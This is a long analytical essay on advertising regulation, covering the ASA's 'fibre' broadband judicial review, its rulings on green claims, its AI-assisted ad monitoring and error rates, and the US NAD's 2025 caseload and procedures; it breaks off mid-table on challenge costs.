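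Mr Justice Murray agreed with the ASA. He found no authority for requiring the average consumer to be well informed about particular features of a product, and he thought courts would struggle to decide which features counted. The average consumer is hypothetical, but the law bases it on the real people an ad is aimed at. A panel can disregard the ignorant and careless among them. Otherwise it must judge what the average member of the group does know about broadband, "rather than what it should know". Murray thought the ASA might have done better to avoid the phrase about a middle point, but he did not accept that it had calculated an average.

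CityFibre's second ground was that the decision was irrational. In effect, much of its argument was that Define had measured whether people noticed and valued the word "fibre", when the issue was whether they understood it. Rose pointed out that the ASA did not claim consumers could tell from "fibre" alone which service they were being offered, but relied on their not caring. But people who don't know what full fibre does can hardly report that they are missing it. She said Define should have asked whether they would have chosen full fibre if the price and everything else had been the same.

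Callaghan answered that the ASA was trying to find out only what people understood by the ads, not which service they preferred. She also denied that Define had steered people towards price, pointing out that it had shown some of them full-fibre ads with lower prices than part-fibre ones. The judge held that the ASA could rationally treat the technical superiority of full fibre as irrelevant to its question. Someone who has just had the difference explained is better informed than the average consumer, so the ASA was entitled to give less weight to Opinion Leader's findings. Define's finding about people's views after the explanation was, strictly speaking, irrelevant for the same reason.

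Rose also criticised how the evidence had reached the Councils. Define's summary said that participants did not notice the word "fibre" in ads, while the body of the report said that they rarely mentioned it. Council members received both the summary and the full report, but could see Opinion Leader's research only on request. The judge accepted that Define might have worded its summary better, but was satisfied that the ASA had considered the whole report.

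The judge's reasoning about explanations is convincing for the question of what an ad conveys, because nobody can find that out by teaching the audience first. It is less convincing for the other half of the legal test, the effect on people's decisions, because that depends on what they would do if they were not misled, which is hard to find out without telling some of them the truth. The judge did not have to address this difficulty, since CityFibre had dropped its two grounds about that half of the test before the hearing. If the ASA was right that the ads gave no false impression, it did not need to consider the effect on decisions. But it had drawn on people's indifference to the word "fibre" when deciding whether the ads gave a false impression.

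### What a judge can and cannot correct

In a judicial review, the court examines whether a public decision was lawful. Both sides accepted that the ASA's decisions can be challenged this way, even though no statute created the ASA. The judge decides questions of law for himself, so Murray could say that starting from consumers' actual knowledge was "the right approach". He asked only whether the ASA's conclusion was irrational when he reviewed how it had applied the law to particular ads. In this he followed earlier judges, who had stressed that the ASA is a specialist body with half a century's experience of interpreting ads.

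A different panel could have read the same 109 interviews and emphasised that about half the participants knew fibre was a type of cable, while hardly any knew how much of the line was copper. It might then have ruled "fibre" misleading, and that ruling would probably have survived in court too. In *ASA's fibre decision is hard to digest*, Lewis Silkin asks whether the ASA should reconsider its policy even though it won, and notes that the case was unusual because CityFibre was challenging a policy announcement rather than a ruling on an ad.

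Sainsbury's had taken the more usual route a few years earlier. In 2013 Tesco advertised its Price Promise scheme, which compared the prices of similar products at the two supermarkets. Sainsbury's complained that some of the products were not really alike. Osborne Clarke (2014) gives fish fillets as one example, where the Sainsbury's version carried Marine Stewardship Council certification. The ASA decided that the products met the same needs and that Tesco could compare them. Sir Hayden Phillips, then the Independent Reviewer, found no substantial flaw in the ASA's decision, and Sainsbury's sought judicial review of his decision.

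Mr Justice Wilkie dismissed the claim in November 2014. Brick Court Chambers' *Administrative Court rejects challenge to supermarket price comparison advertising* (2014), from the chambers of Tesco's barristers, explains that he found the ASA and the Reviewer had acted lawfully in relying on their expert judgment. The court was two steps away from the question of whether shoppers were misled, because it was reviewing a Reviewer who had himself looked only for substantial flaws. Sainsbury's therefore did not contradict itself when it told The Grocer that it respected the finding that the Reviewer had acted lawfully but still thought the comparison fundamentally misleading.

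Legal pressure sometimes works. When UK2 Numbers threatened to sue over a ruling on one of its ads, the Reviewer partly changed his mind, and the court later ordered him to pay the costs of the claim, according to 5RB's *ASA reviewer to pay judicial review costs*. But a company is unlikely to win if its only argument is that the ASA misjudged what consumers would understand.

### "Fibre" since the judgment

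By May 2023 full fibre was available to 52% of UK homes, according to Ofcom's *Improving broadband information for consumers* (2023). Ofcom had already tried and failed to get broadband companies to agree on common terms. In March 2023 it proposed that they should use "fibre" and "full-fibre" only for lines that are fibre all the way to the home, but it dropped this restriction from its final guidance. Since 16 September 2024, companies have had to describe the technology in a clear word or two, such as "full-fibre", "part-fibre", "copper" or "cable", both where they sell the service online and in the contract. Ofcom considers "fibre" on its own too ambiguous for that description, but companies can still use it in product names.

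Ofcom's guidance doesn't cover advertising, as ISPreview's *Ofcom UK start enforcing rules on misleading use of fibre broadband* (2024) points out. A company can therefore attract customers with an ad for "fibre", then tell them when they sign up that the line is part-fibre. Both sets of rules can apply to the same web page, because the ASA's remit includes sales information on companies' own sites.

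In its response to Ofcom's proposals, the ASA (2023) restated its 2017 finding and pointed out that Ofcom had not assessed whether "fibre" in ads was likely to mislead, which Ofcom acknowledges in its own research. The ASA said it would consider whether the time was right for another review. In September 2024 it told ISPreview that it was "keeping a watching brief" (*New Ofcom Rule on Misleading "Fibre" Terminology Puts Spotlight on Ads Watchdog*, 2024). It has acted against a company that promoted a wireless service as "full fibre", which was a more clear-cut case.

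There is now a good deal of evidence that people are confused about full fibre, though it doesn't prove that ads caused the confusion. Ofcom found that only 46% of customers who said they had full fibre lived in an area where it was available, so more than half must have been wrong about their own connection. ISPreview reports that in a survey for the broadband provider Zen, 68% of people were confident they could define "full fibre", but only a third of those picked the right definition.

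CityFibre asked a more relevant question while its case was pending. *Two thirds of broadband customers believe "fibre" should mean fibre-to-the-premises* reports that, of 3,400 broadband customers CityFibre surveyed, 65% said their provider had described their connection as "fibre", but only 17% thought such a connection would include copper. CityFibre had an obvious interest in the result, and some of the other 83% may have had no view about copper. But if many of them did take "fibre" to exclude copper, the word was giving them a false impression, which the ASA had decided was unlikely.

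The spread of full fibre is probably a stronger reason to look again. In 2017 about 98% of households could not buy full fibre, so misunderstanding the difference could rarely have affected their choice. By 2023 more than half could buy it. A new study could show some people an ad for "fibre" and others the same ad with "part-fibre" instead, at the same price and speed, and compare what they believed and chose. Define's second-stage script asked people to imagine an ad without the word "fibre", but only if there was time.

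### When most people are equally uninformed

Under the judgment, an ad can still mislead when the misunderstanding it relies on is common. Someone who believes "fibre" means a line without copper has a specific false belief, and an ad that relies on it can mislead them. A panel that takes consumers as they are has to take that belief into account. Someone who thinks "fibre" just means modern broadband doesn't hold that belief, so an ad for a part-fibre service may tell them nothing untrue. The ASA thought most of Define's participants were in this second group. That was a reasonable reading of the interviews, but only seven people in 109 knew the full details, so the ASA was judging how to describe widespread ignorance.

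But advertisers help to determine what people know. Companies had been selling part-fibre broadband as "fibre" for at least nine years when Define asked people what the word meant, and this had probably done a lot to make it vague. The ASA then relied on that vagueness when it decided that the word was harmless. Similarly, if every kettle manufacturer advertised the time to boil a single cup, people might eventually learn to ignore boiling times. A survey would find that hardly anyone noticed the figure or cared about it, and a panel could conclude that it misled nobody. But buyers would have lost a useful way of comparing kettles, and a company whose kettle did boil quickly when full would struggle to convince anyone.

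CityFibre's alternative would have made the ASA decide what people must know about broadband to count as reasonably well informed. Murray observed that CityFibre's answer suited its commercial interests, and a part-fibre company would no doubt have proposed a different one. Choosing between them is partly a decision about which technology the public should be encouraged to buy. Ofcom is better placed to deal with that than an advertising panel, because it can require companies to give customers the missing information without first showing that an ad misled anyone.

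## Environmental claims: from single rulings to automated monitoring

The ASA let broadband companies keep using the word "fibre" partly because it meant so little to readers. A few years later, it found that people were also unsure what "carbon neutral" meant, but this time it told advertisers to explain what they meant by it. It has since ruled on dozens of ads that make environmental claims, and it found many of these ads with its own software. The ads often use very similar words, so the rulings are a good test of whether the ASA interprets such words consistently.

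### What people think "carbon neutral" means

A company can call itself carbon neutral because it has cut its emissions or because it pays someone else to prevent or absorb an amount equal to what it emits, which is called offsetting. In 2022 the ASA published research by the firm Jigsaw into how the public understands "carbon neutral" and "net zero". People often came across both terms but did not agree on what they meant. They tended to assume that a carbon neutral company had actually reduced its emissions, and some felt misled when they learned about offsetting.

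Like Jigsaw's participants, those in the fibre study changed their views after an explanation, and the High Court held that such views were irrelevant to what an ad conveyed. But Jigsaw's participants already held a fairly definite false belief before the explanation. The CAP Code is also stricter about environmental claims than about broadband claims. Rule 11.1 requires the basis of an environmental claim to be clear, and rule 11.2 requires the same of the meaning of every term. Vagueness, which helped the broadband companies, can therefore be enough to put a green ad in breach.

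CAP updated its guidance in early 2023, and advertisers should now say how far a claim depends on cutting emissions and how far on offsetting (BusinessGreen, *ASA calls on advertisers to avoid 'unqualified' net zero claims*). Formal rulings on green issues rose from 10 in 2021 to 16 in 2022 and 29 in 2023, according to JMW's *The ASA and green claims*, and 25 of the 2023 rulings went against the advertiser.

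### Airlines and the word "sustainably"

Five of the 2023 rulings concerned airlines. That July, the monitoring software picked up a Google ad for Lufthansa that ended with the words "Fly more sustainably". Lufthansa said the phrase referred to options such as its Green Fares, according to the travel trade paper TTG. With these fares, passengers on European flights could pay extra to fund a 20% contribution of sustainable aviation fuel and offset the remaining emissions.

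In December 2023, the ASA ruled against Lufthansa, Air France and Etihad. Etihad had advertised its "environmental advocacy". According to The Drum's *Air France, Lufthansa and Etihad ads banned over sustainability claims* (2023), the Air France ad spoke of the airline's commitment to protecting the environment. The ASA reasoned that flying causes substantial emissions and that no commercially viable technology yet existed to support an absolute green claim by an airline. CMS concluded that a shortage of space does not excuse advertisers from giving the basis of a claim, and that withdrawing an ad may not be enough to avoid a formal ruling.

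The reasoning about technology also applies beyond these three cases. If no airline can have the evidence, staff who find another ad calling flights sustainable only have to decide whether the ad makes the same claim, without examining that airline's fuel or fleet.

### "Sustainable" clothes

On 3 December 2025 the ASA published rulings on three Google ads for clothing, all from June 2025. Its software had found the ads, and the rulings list no member of the public as a complainant. The table compares the rulings on Nike (ASA (2025)), Lacoste (ASA (2025)) and Superdry (ASA (2025)).

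| Advertiser | Words in the ad | What the ASA took the claim to cover | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike | "Sustainable Materials" | All Nike tennis polo shirts | Shirts at least 75% recycled; recycled polyester causes lower emissions up to the factory gate |
| Lacoste | "Sustainable […] clothing" | All Lacoste Kids clothes | Smaller environmental footprint than the 2022 range at every main stage of the life cycle |
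| Superdry | "Sustainable Style" | All Superdry clothes, shoes and accessories | 64% of items contained some sustainably sourced material |

In the Nike ruling, the ASA thought consumers would take the claim to mean that the shirts, over their whole life cycle, would "at the very least have no detrimental impact on the environment". The Lacoste and Superdry rulings use the same words and repeat most of the surrounding reasoning, including the finding that "sustainable" was "ambiguous and unclear".

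The three ads did not make quite the same claim, although the rulings look very consistent. Lacoste called its clothing sustainable, while Nike applied the word only to materials. Nike argued that consumers would understand that some of its products, though not all, contained materials chosen to reduce their environmental impact. That is at least a plausible reading of a two-word phrase at the end of a search ad. To support its own interpretation, the ASA only cited guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on green claims in fashion. According to that guidance, consumers are likely to assume that a "sustainable" product as a whole has a positive effect on the environment, or at least no adverse one. None of the three rulings refers to a survey of shoppers.

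There is also some tension between calling a word ambiguous and deciding what people will take it to mean. The ASA could have ruled on the ambiguity alone, which is a breach under rules 11.1 and 11.2. It also found that the companies lacked adequate evidence, and that finding depends entirely on the meaning it chose. Lacoste had assessed every product in its children's range from raw materials to disposal, and reported that the footprint was 19% smaller for raw materials and 17% smaller for manufacturing than in 2022. This was good evidence of improvement, but the ASA wanted evidence of no harm, which hardly any company could provide for a new garment.

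Simmons & Simmons' *Unsustainable advertising* saw signs of a "cookie cutter approach" in how the ASA treats certain words, even though the advertisers appeared to have fairly strong environmental credentials. That seems right, although the approach has advantages. Advertisers can predict the result, and the ASA doesn't have to decide whether Lacoste's progress is more impressive than Superdry's. In practice, clothing companies can no longer use "sustainable" without qualification, and it would probably help them if the ASA said so directly.

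They can still advertise the facts behind it. "Kids' range: raw-material footprint 19% lower than in 2022" would easily fit in one 90-character line of a Google ad, though the ASA might ask for more detail about the calculation. But more specific wording is not automatically safe. In June 2026, the ASA banned three companies' Google ads for recycled shoes and clothing (Lawler, 2026, *Adidas, Uniqlo, Calvin Klein adverts banned over green claims*).

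### Grind's "carbon positive delivery"

In November 2026 the ASA returned to offsetting, ruling against four companies that had advertised carbon neutral or carbon positive delivery. One was the coffee company Grind, whose Google search ad promised "Carbon Positive Delivery". According to Young (2026), in *ASA bans Grind coffee ad over "Carbon Positive Delivery" claim*, Grind said in its defence that it paid a third party to offset each delivery's estimated emissions by funding a carbon removal scheme. It said it had decided more than a year earlier to replace "carbon positive" with "carbon neutral", which it thought people understood better, but had overlooked this ad.

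The ASA thought consumers could take the phrase as "broadly synonymous" with carbon neutral, or could think Grind was doing something more effective than a carbon neutral scheme. It did not need to choose between these meanings, because under either one the ad left out whether Grind was cutting emissions or buying credits. The ASA ruled that this information was material and that the ad was likely to mislead.

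The ASA would have ruled against the ad even if it had used a different adjective. The kitchenware shop ProCook and SportsShoes.com had both written "carbon neutral", and the ASA ruled against them for the same omission (Sillitoe, 2026, *ASA ruling*). The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap also wrote "carbon neutral", but its claim covered a much longer journey, from the factory through international freight to the customer's door. The ASA treated all four ads alike, which is easier to defend here than in the clothing cases because each ad lacked the same piece of information, and the ASA's research had found that people tend to assume emissions have fallen.

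It also rejected the argument that the ads had no room to explain the claim. A Google search ad allows 270 characters, and "via offsetting" would have used about 15 of them. The companies' landing pages didn't explain it either.

The ruling on Grind is harder to reconcile with the one on Nike. The Code requires an environmental claim to reflect a product's full life cycle unless the ad says otherwise. The ASA accepted that the word "delivery" limited Grind's claim, so Grind did not have to account for growing and roasting the coffee, but it did not accept that "materials" limited Nike's claim in the same way. Someone defending both decisions could say that delivery is a separate service, whereas a shirt is little more than its materials, or that "sustainable" is a broader word than "carbon", but neither explanation appears in the Nike ruling.

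Nike would probably have lost anyway, because its ad didn't say what made the materials sustainable. But the difference matters to other advertisers, who need to know whether naming one part of a product limits the claim to that part.

### When the advertiser wins

In June 2023 the ASA ruled against Shell ads that promoted renewable electricity and car charging without mentioning how much of Shell's business was still oil and gas. Two years later it rejected complaints about another Shell ad because, ASA and CAP explain, that ad balanced its references to lower-carbon work with clear context about continued investment in oil and gas. The decisions are consistent, since Shell was much the same sort of company in both years but the later ad included the context the earlier ones left out.

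The ASA also reached different decisions on two banks' ads. In 2022 it ruled against HSBC posters about the bank's climate investments because they omitted its financing of high-emission industries. It later rejected complaints about a Barclays ad for advisory services to businesses, deciding that the ad made no claim about the bank's wider carbon footprint and so didn't need to describe it. The result depended on the audience and the scope of the claim, and another panel might have judged both differently.

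The ASA upheld only part of a complaint by the naturalist and broadcaster Chris Packham about "Let's Eat Balanced", a campaign for British meat and dairy by the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a public body funded by farmers. Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA thought consumers would take the campaign's carbon footprint figures to include cooking and waste at home. AHDB's evidence covered emissions only as far as the shop, so the ASA ruled those claims misleading. But the ASA thought people would take pictures of cows in grassy fields to show how some British cows live, not all of them. It had research showing that most British cattle had access to the outdoors, and it rejected that part of the complaint.

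Nike had asked for much the same treatment when it argued that its ad referred to some products and not all. The difference may be justified, because a picture of a few cows is probably less likely to suggest a universal claim than a sentence about a product range. The ASA has not set out a general rule for when consumers will take an ad to mean "some" and when they will take it to mean "all", although that judgment can decide a case before anyone looks at the evidence.

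The AHDB case was also very slow. The seven ads appeared between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Mondaq, and the ruling came out on 13 May 2026, more than 14 months after the last ad. The ASA's target for such cases is 23 weeks, and the clothing and delivery rulings appeared within about 24 weeks of the ads. A three-part complaint about television, press and online ads is bound to take longer than one about a two-word phrase. The ASA is also much slower when it has to work out a new meaning than when an earlier decision has settled it.

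### How earlier decisions guide later ones

The ASA calls its published rulings "a transparent record of our policy". A ruling formally concerns only one ad, which must not appear again "in the form investigated". But other advertisers read it as a guide to what they may say, and staff cite the same principles in later drafts. The Council can distinguish an earlier case on its facts or change its mind, because its past decisions do not strictly bind it as a higher court's decisions bind a lower court. A sudden, unexplained reversal would still invite a legal challenge.

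Policy can also shift without an announcement. Before the 2023 rulings, the ASA had decided that the slogan "fly greener, fly easyJet" didn't mislead. A lawyer writing on Mondaq points out that easyJet's comparison had a clear basis and sound evidence, and that the claim wasn't absolute, but says it is "anybody's guess" whether the ASA would decide the case that way now. An advertiser who found only the easyJet ruling could misjudge current policy.

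Guidance helps because it puts the lessons of several rulings in one place. CAP writes its own, and the clothing rulings show that the ASA also uses guidance from the CMA, which enforces consumer law. Sharing guidance makes a company less likely to get different answers from the two regulators. But one regulator can also adopt the other's generalisation about what consumers assume without anyone testing it on the ad in question.

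A company with a specific draft can ask CAP's Copy Advice team, which reviews non-broadcast ads before they appear. The team answered 4,343 queries in 2025, and ASA and CAP report that it met its 24-hour deadline for 99% of queries in the first half of the year. If the kettle maker had asked about "Boils in 45 seconds", an adviser would probably have suggested adding "one cup". The team's advice does not bind the Council, so the maker could follow it and still lose if the Council thought people would not notice the addition. Even so, an answer within a day is much more useful to most companies than a ruling several months after the ad has run.

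An Enforcement Notice extends a ruling to a whole trade. Suppose the Council ruled that an advertised boiling time implies a full kettle unless the ad prominently says otherwise. After a notice to kettle manufacturers, staff could apply that interpretation to companies that never had a chance to contest it. This is efficient and usually fair when ads are nearly identical, but it is less fair to a company whose wording differs slightly, because staff decide whether the difference matters.

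### How Active Ad Monitoring works

The ASA can apply a ruling across a market only if it can find the ads. It used to rely on complaints and manual searches. Its Active Ad Monitoring system scanned 28 million ads in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023, and nearly 60 million in 2025. The ASA describes the general process in a briefing note and gives the details of one project in the appendix to its *Pulse Report* (2026), a study of environmental claims.

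1. **Capture.** The system collects ads from social media, search results and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own tools and private datasets. For the environmental study it collected Google and website banner ads from September to November 2025.
2. **Filtering.** Software removes incomplete ads. In this study a machine learning model also removed ads aimed at businesses, a distinction it got right 92% of the time. This left 7.7 million ads.
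3. **Classification.** Another model discarded ads with no environmental theme. A large language model then decided whether each remaining ad made an environmental claim and extracted the words. A last step sorted the claims into absolute ones, such as "eco-friendly", and comparative ones, such as "greener".
4. **Human review.** In ordinary monitoring, staff receive a weekly list of ads that the system has flagged, with an explanation of the possible problem in each. They decide which ones really do seem to break the rules.
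5. **Action.** Staff contact the advertiser, ask a platform to remove the ad or open an investigation. What they learn goes back into the system.

The environmental study stopped after classification because its purpose was to count claims, not judge them. The models flagged about 61,000 ads, just under 1% of the total, and three-quarters of the claims were absolute. Absolute claims usually need stronger evidence, but some of the companies may well have had it, so the study does not show how many of the 61,000 ads were misleading.

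### The published error rates

The ASA estimates that about 87% of the ads flagged in the environmental study contained an environmental claim (the models' precision), and that the models flagged about 63% of all the ads that contained one (their recall). If those estimates hold for the whole collection, about 53,000 of the 61,000 flagged ads contained an environmental claim, and the models missed another 31,000 that did.

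They did much better with explicit terms, finding 93% of ads that said "plastic free" and 88% of those that said "biodegradable". They did worse with vaguer language such as "ethical" or "save money on energy bills", which may or may not suggest an environmental benefit. The ASA points out that consumers and its own experts may also interpret such phrases inconsistently. So some of the missing 37% reflects disagreement about what an ad implies, and some reflects software missing obvious claims. The system is best at finding express claims, which are also the easiest for a panel to judge.

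Finding a claim is much simpler than deciding whether it breaks a rule. The ASA tried the harder task in a trial on alcohol advertising, described in its *Pulse Report* (2025). It gave a large language model the alcohol section of the CAP Code, examples from past rulings and the principles its experts use, then used the model to assess nearly 6,000 ads. Staff reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of those it passed.

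The model's precision was about 40% and its recall about 65%, so for every 100 ads with a possible problem, it would have found 65 and also flagged about 98 harmless ones. That makes it poor at judging ads but useful for finding ones to review. Staff concluded that about 96% of the ads for alcoholic drinks complied, so they would have had to read about 25 ads at random to find one that might not. With the model's help, they had to read two or three.

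The recall figure is probably the less reliable of the two. When problems are rare, a sample of unflagged ads will contain very few of them, so one or two more could change the estimate considerably. Both figures also measure agreement with ASA staff, so a model could score 100% and still be wrong about what consumers understand if staff were wrong in the same way.

The trial covered alcohol rules, many of which concern issues such as appeal to children, so its figures don't transfer directly to misleading claims. The ASA has not published precision or recall for the whole system or for its detection of misleading environmental claims. An academic study, *Evaluating AI Models for Food and Alcohol Advertisement Classification Against Human Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern. Models agreed closely with dieticians on some features of ads but less closely on marketing strategies.

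### Five ads in 140,000

In April 2024 the ASA reported in *Clearing the air* on whether airlines were following its 2023 rulings. Its system searched about 140,000 air travel ads for claims like those it had ruled against. Staff checked the flagged ads and found five, all from one advertiser, that didn't follow the rulings. The advertiser removed them, and the ASA concluded that it could concentrate on other priorities.

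Five is a minimum, because the search may have missed some offending ads. Nobody checked all 140,000 ads by hand, and the ASA gave no error rates for this search. But offending ads were probably still rare. If the search had the 63% recall of the later environmental study, the true number would be about eight. If it found only one offending ad in ten, there would have been 50 in 140,000.

The mix of ads in the total matters more. Most travel ads are about prices and destinations, and an ad that never mentions the environment can't make a misleading claim about it. The ASA did not say how many of the 140,000 ads made any green claim. If 50,000 did, five bad ones would be an excellent result, but if only ten did, half of them were bad.

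A later check of travel agents shows how large this effect can be. ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025) covered 362,000 ads, of which 319 made environmental claims. Staff thought 213 of those probably broke the rules. That is 0.06% of all the ads but 67% of the ones with a green claim. Both percentages are correct, but a reader would get a very different impression of the industry depending on which one they saw. The ASA's announcement, *Environmental claims by travel agents*, gives different figures of 329 ads with green claims and a 56% failure rate, although 213 out of 329 would be 65%.

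The airline figure also covers only particular kinds of wording. It is good evidence that ads calling flights sustainable had become rare, but airlines could still make other green claims. Browne Jacobson's (2026) review of rulings for July 2026 describes an ASA project on carbon offsetting in air travel. The monitoring system had flagged an airline's LinkedIn ads inviting people to "Travel consciously by offsetting your flight's carbon footprint". The airline showed that it had an offsetting programme, but its evidence did not satisfy the ASA.

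It is also hard to say how much the rulings changed. The ASA did not publish a matching count from before 2023, so the offending phrases may already have been fairly uncommon. Airlines also had other reasons to be careful, including pressure from campaigners and the prospect of CMA fines. The rulings probably had an effect, since they named well-known airlines and got a lot of press coverage, but a matching count from the year before them would make the case for that much stronger.

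### Who chooses the cases

In 2012 the ASA spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 the figures were 45% and 38%. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, says the ASA has room to shift further towards proactive work, but that complaints work remains vital and the ASA must not cut it "too far or too fast".

Proactive work reaches ads that nobody would complain about. A shopper who sees "carbon neutral delivery" can't easily find out that the claim depends on offsetting. The ASA can also choose similar ads and rule on them together, which makes it easier to treat companies alike. The travel sweep flagged hotels with "eco" in their names, and nine months later BusinessGreen's *ASA bans 'misleading' adverts promoting 'eco' holiday resorts* (2026) reported rulings on two travel companies' campaigns.

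But a complaint is also a small piece of evidence about how someone outside the ASA understood an ad, even though complainants, like Packham, are not always typical consumers. In the clothing cases, software found the ads, staff decided what was wrong with them and the Council agreed. The only outsiders to offer a different interpretation were the advertisers, who had a stake in the result.

The process can also reinforce itself. Staff look for words the Council has ruled against before, and in the alcohol trial they gave the model past rulings as examples, so the ads it finds are likely to lead to similar rulings. This helps keep rulings consistent, but if the Council misjudged in an early case what consumers think "sustainable" means, the software would help it repeat the mistake more often. The ASA could check by showing the Nike ad to a few hundred shoppers and asking what they took "sustainable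 materials" to mean.

The ASA also uses AI in formal investigations, after it has chosen a case. Its data science director, Adam Davison, says the tools cannot replace many of the "subtle and subjective judgements" that staff make. The ASA's objectives for 2026 included introducing generative AI to help process cases and monitoring the effect of doing so. Savings would be welcome because the average formal investigation cost £1,767 in the first half of 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure after inflation. The full-year average was lower, but the ASA has not said whether AI contributed.

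It also hasn't explained exactly what the tools do. Using AI to sort a company's evidence or summarise a long reply carries a modest risk if staff check the result. Using it to draft the paragraph on how consumers would understand an ad is riskier, because a language model given the Nike, Lacoste and Superdry rulings would very likely produce the same paragraph again. Council members rely heavily on the staff's draft, so they should know whether a person or a model first drafted the interpretation.

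## NAD's 2025 docket: competitors who pay for a decision

Anyone can complain to the ASA about a poster free of charge. In the United States, the kettle maker's most likely opponent is another kettle maker, which would have to pay at least $8,000 to bring a case. NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, none of them brought by a consumer. Competitors brought 106, NAD opened 34 itself and public interest groups brought three.

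BBB National Programs counts 87 of these cases on the standard track, 26 on SWIFT (the fast track for a single well-defined issue) and six on a longer track for complex evidence. It also counts 24 compliance cases, in which NAD checked whether an advertiser had followed an earlier decision.

| Outcome | Competitor | NAD itself | Public interest group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supported every claim | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
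| Evidence supported some claims | 19 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
| Advertiser should change or drop the claims | 41 | 17 | 0 | 58 |
| Closed without a decision on the claims | 12 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Referred to a government agency | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Compliance case | 23 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 106 | 34 | 3 | 143 |

### Six complete wins in 92 decisions

NAD ruled on the substance of the claims in 92 cases, and the advertiser won outright in only six of them (6.5%). Three of those wins went to Procter & Gamble, which defended its Crest toothpaste and whitening strips against the oral-care company GuruNanda. It also won part of a fourth case against GuruNanda. Without those four cases, advertisers won outright in three out of 88.

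So NAD found fault with something in 93% of the cases it decided, close to the ASA's 90% uphold rate. This rate doesn't apply to American advertising as a whole, because challengers choose their targets carefully. A company that pays tens of thousands of dollars, and usually a law firm as well, will pick the claim its rival can least easily defend. Some disputes may also have ended before reaching NAD because the rival answered a lawyer's letter with good evidence.

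NAD counts an advertiser among the six only if it wins on every claim, and many challenges attack several claims at once. An advertiser with a 60% chance on each of five independent claims would win all five only 8% of the time. The SWIFT cases would be the fairest test, because each concerns a single issue, but BBB National Programs doesn't break outcomes down by track.

The duty of substantiation also favours the challenger, which doesn't have to prove the claim false.

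### Who the challengers are

The annual report's case list shows 83 challenges by competitors, excluding compliance cases. Eight companies brought 43 of them: Procter & Gamble (eight), AT&T (seven), GuruNanda (six), Novo Nordisk and the supplement company JB7 (five each), and T-Mobile, Eli Lilly and the air-purifier maker Vesync (four each). Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly challenged pharmacies, clinics and other sellers of compounded versions of their weight-loss drugs, and none of the nine advertisers they challenged won even in part.

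Companies often challenge each other in turn. An advertiser that wants to dispute its challenger's own ads has to file a separate case. In 2025 GuruNanda and Oral Essentials challenged each other's ads for whitening products, as did ZenBusiness and Tailor Brands, two firms that help people set up companies. As a result, markets where large rivals watch each other are closely policed. One example is mobile phone service, which together with other telecoms produced 17 cases.

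A challenger pays mainly for the chance that its rival will change the ad. NAD awards no damages, and both sides agree not to issue press releases about the decision or use it in promotion. In BakerHostetler's podcast *NAD Trips and Tricks 2026* (2026), Amy Mudge, one of the law firm's advertising specialists, recalls a challenger that sent a decision to important retailers during negotiations over shelf space. NAD excluded that challenger from the advertiser's appeal.

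### The standard track

Suppose a rival challenges "Boils in 45 seconds" on the standard track. *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (BBB National Programs, 2025), which took effect in July 2025, sets out the procedure. All periods are in business days.

1. The rival files a complaint of up to 20 pages, plus exhibits, and identifies every express and implied claim it wants NAD to consider.
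2. The kettle maker has 15 days to respond, in up to 20 pages, with its evidence.
3. The rival has 10 days to reply, again in up to 20 pages.
4. The kettle maker has another 10 days and 20 pages for a final response.
5. NAD may meet the parties within the next 15 days. They can't introduce new evidence at this stage unless NAD asks for it.
6. NAD has 20 days to write its decision. It sends the decision to the kettle maker, which has five days to say whether it will comply or appeal.

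That makes 70 business days, or 14 weeks, from the kettle maker's receipt of the complaint to the decision. BakerHostetler's lawyers say a full case takes about six months in practice. NAD can ask for more information, and the parties can agree to extensions. A challenger that wants a faster decision can give up its reply, and the advertiser then has no need to file a final response.

The rival has a strong incentive to find weaknesses in the evidence, and often the expertise to do it. A kettle manufacturer, for example, can buy a competitor's kettle, fill it to the line and time how long it takes to boil. ASA staff normally have to work from what the advertiser and the complainant send them, and a member of the public who complains about a poster is unlikely to send test results.

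The advertiser can, however, ask NAD to keep trade secrets confidential from the challenger. It can't withhold research into how consumers understood the ad, and it must give the challenger a full summary of whatever it does withhold. Daniel Kaufman, Mudge's colleague, describes a hair-colour case in which the advertiser at first supplied its results but not its methods, so the challenger couldn't judge whether the tests were fair. NAD now reserves the right to disregard confidential evidence if the challenger can't respond to it properly. That seems right, because otherwise an advertiser could avoid the scrutiny that the system relies on.

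### What SWIFT leaves out

SWIFT produces a decision within 20 business days by limiting how much the parties can argue. NAD first takes up to two days to decide whether the issue is simple enough for SWIFT. The advertiser has four days to object and ten to answer the complaint, and the ten days keep running while NAD considers the objection. Each side can submit up to five pages and five exhibits. The challenger cannot reply, so the advertiser's answer is normally the last submission. Any meeting takes place by phone or video within five days. NAD can ask for more information, but this can delay the decision by no more than ten days.

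When NAD launched SWIFT in April 2020, the process accepted three types of case: inadequate disclosures, misleading prices and express claims that needed no complex evidence. NAD later added implied claims, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, because the restriction to express claims had kept out some simple cases. Mudge remembers many early arguments about whether a claim was express or implied.

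This change suggests that NAD can settle what an ad means much faster than it can settle the evidence behind it. Mudge describes an ad that said beer shouldn't taste like water. Her side argued that the ad implied a competitor's beer did taste like water, a claim that would need a taste test. The advertiser said the line was a joke, and it had no taste test. The case stayed in SWIFT because NAD only had to decide whether the ad made the claim. NAD decided that it did and recommended dropping the ad.

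The kettle poster would suit SWIFT for the same reason. If the maker had never claimed that a full kettle boils in 45 seconds, the only question would be whether the poster implied it. But SWIFT excludes cases that need consumer research, so NAD would answer from its own reading of the poster. The fast track therefore gives the quickest decisions in cases where NAD has the least evidence of what people understood.

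The complex track, by contrast, allows 30 pages per submission, an agreed timetable and 30 days for the decision. Only six cases used it in 2025, which Mudge attributes to challengers not wanting to pay more for a slower result.

In July 2026 BakerHostetler reported NAD's preliminary figures for the year. About 40% of cases were standard-track challenges, and monitoring, compliance and SWIFT each made up about 20%. The mix was almost the same in 2025, with 38% standard-track, 23% monitoring, 17% compliance and 18% SWIFT. The firm's lawyers had expected more SWIFT cases.

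### What a challenge costs

| Challenger's annual revenue | Standard | SWIFT | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
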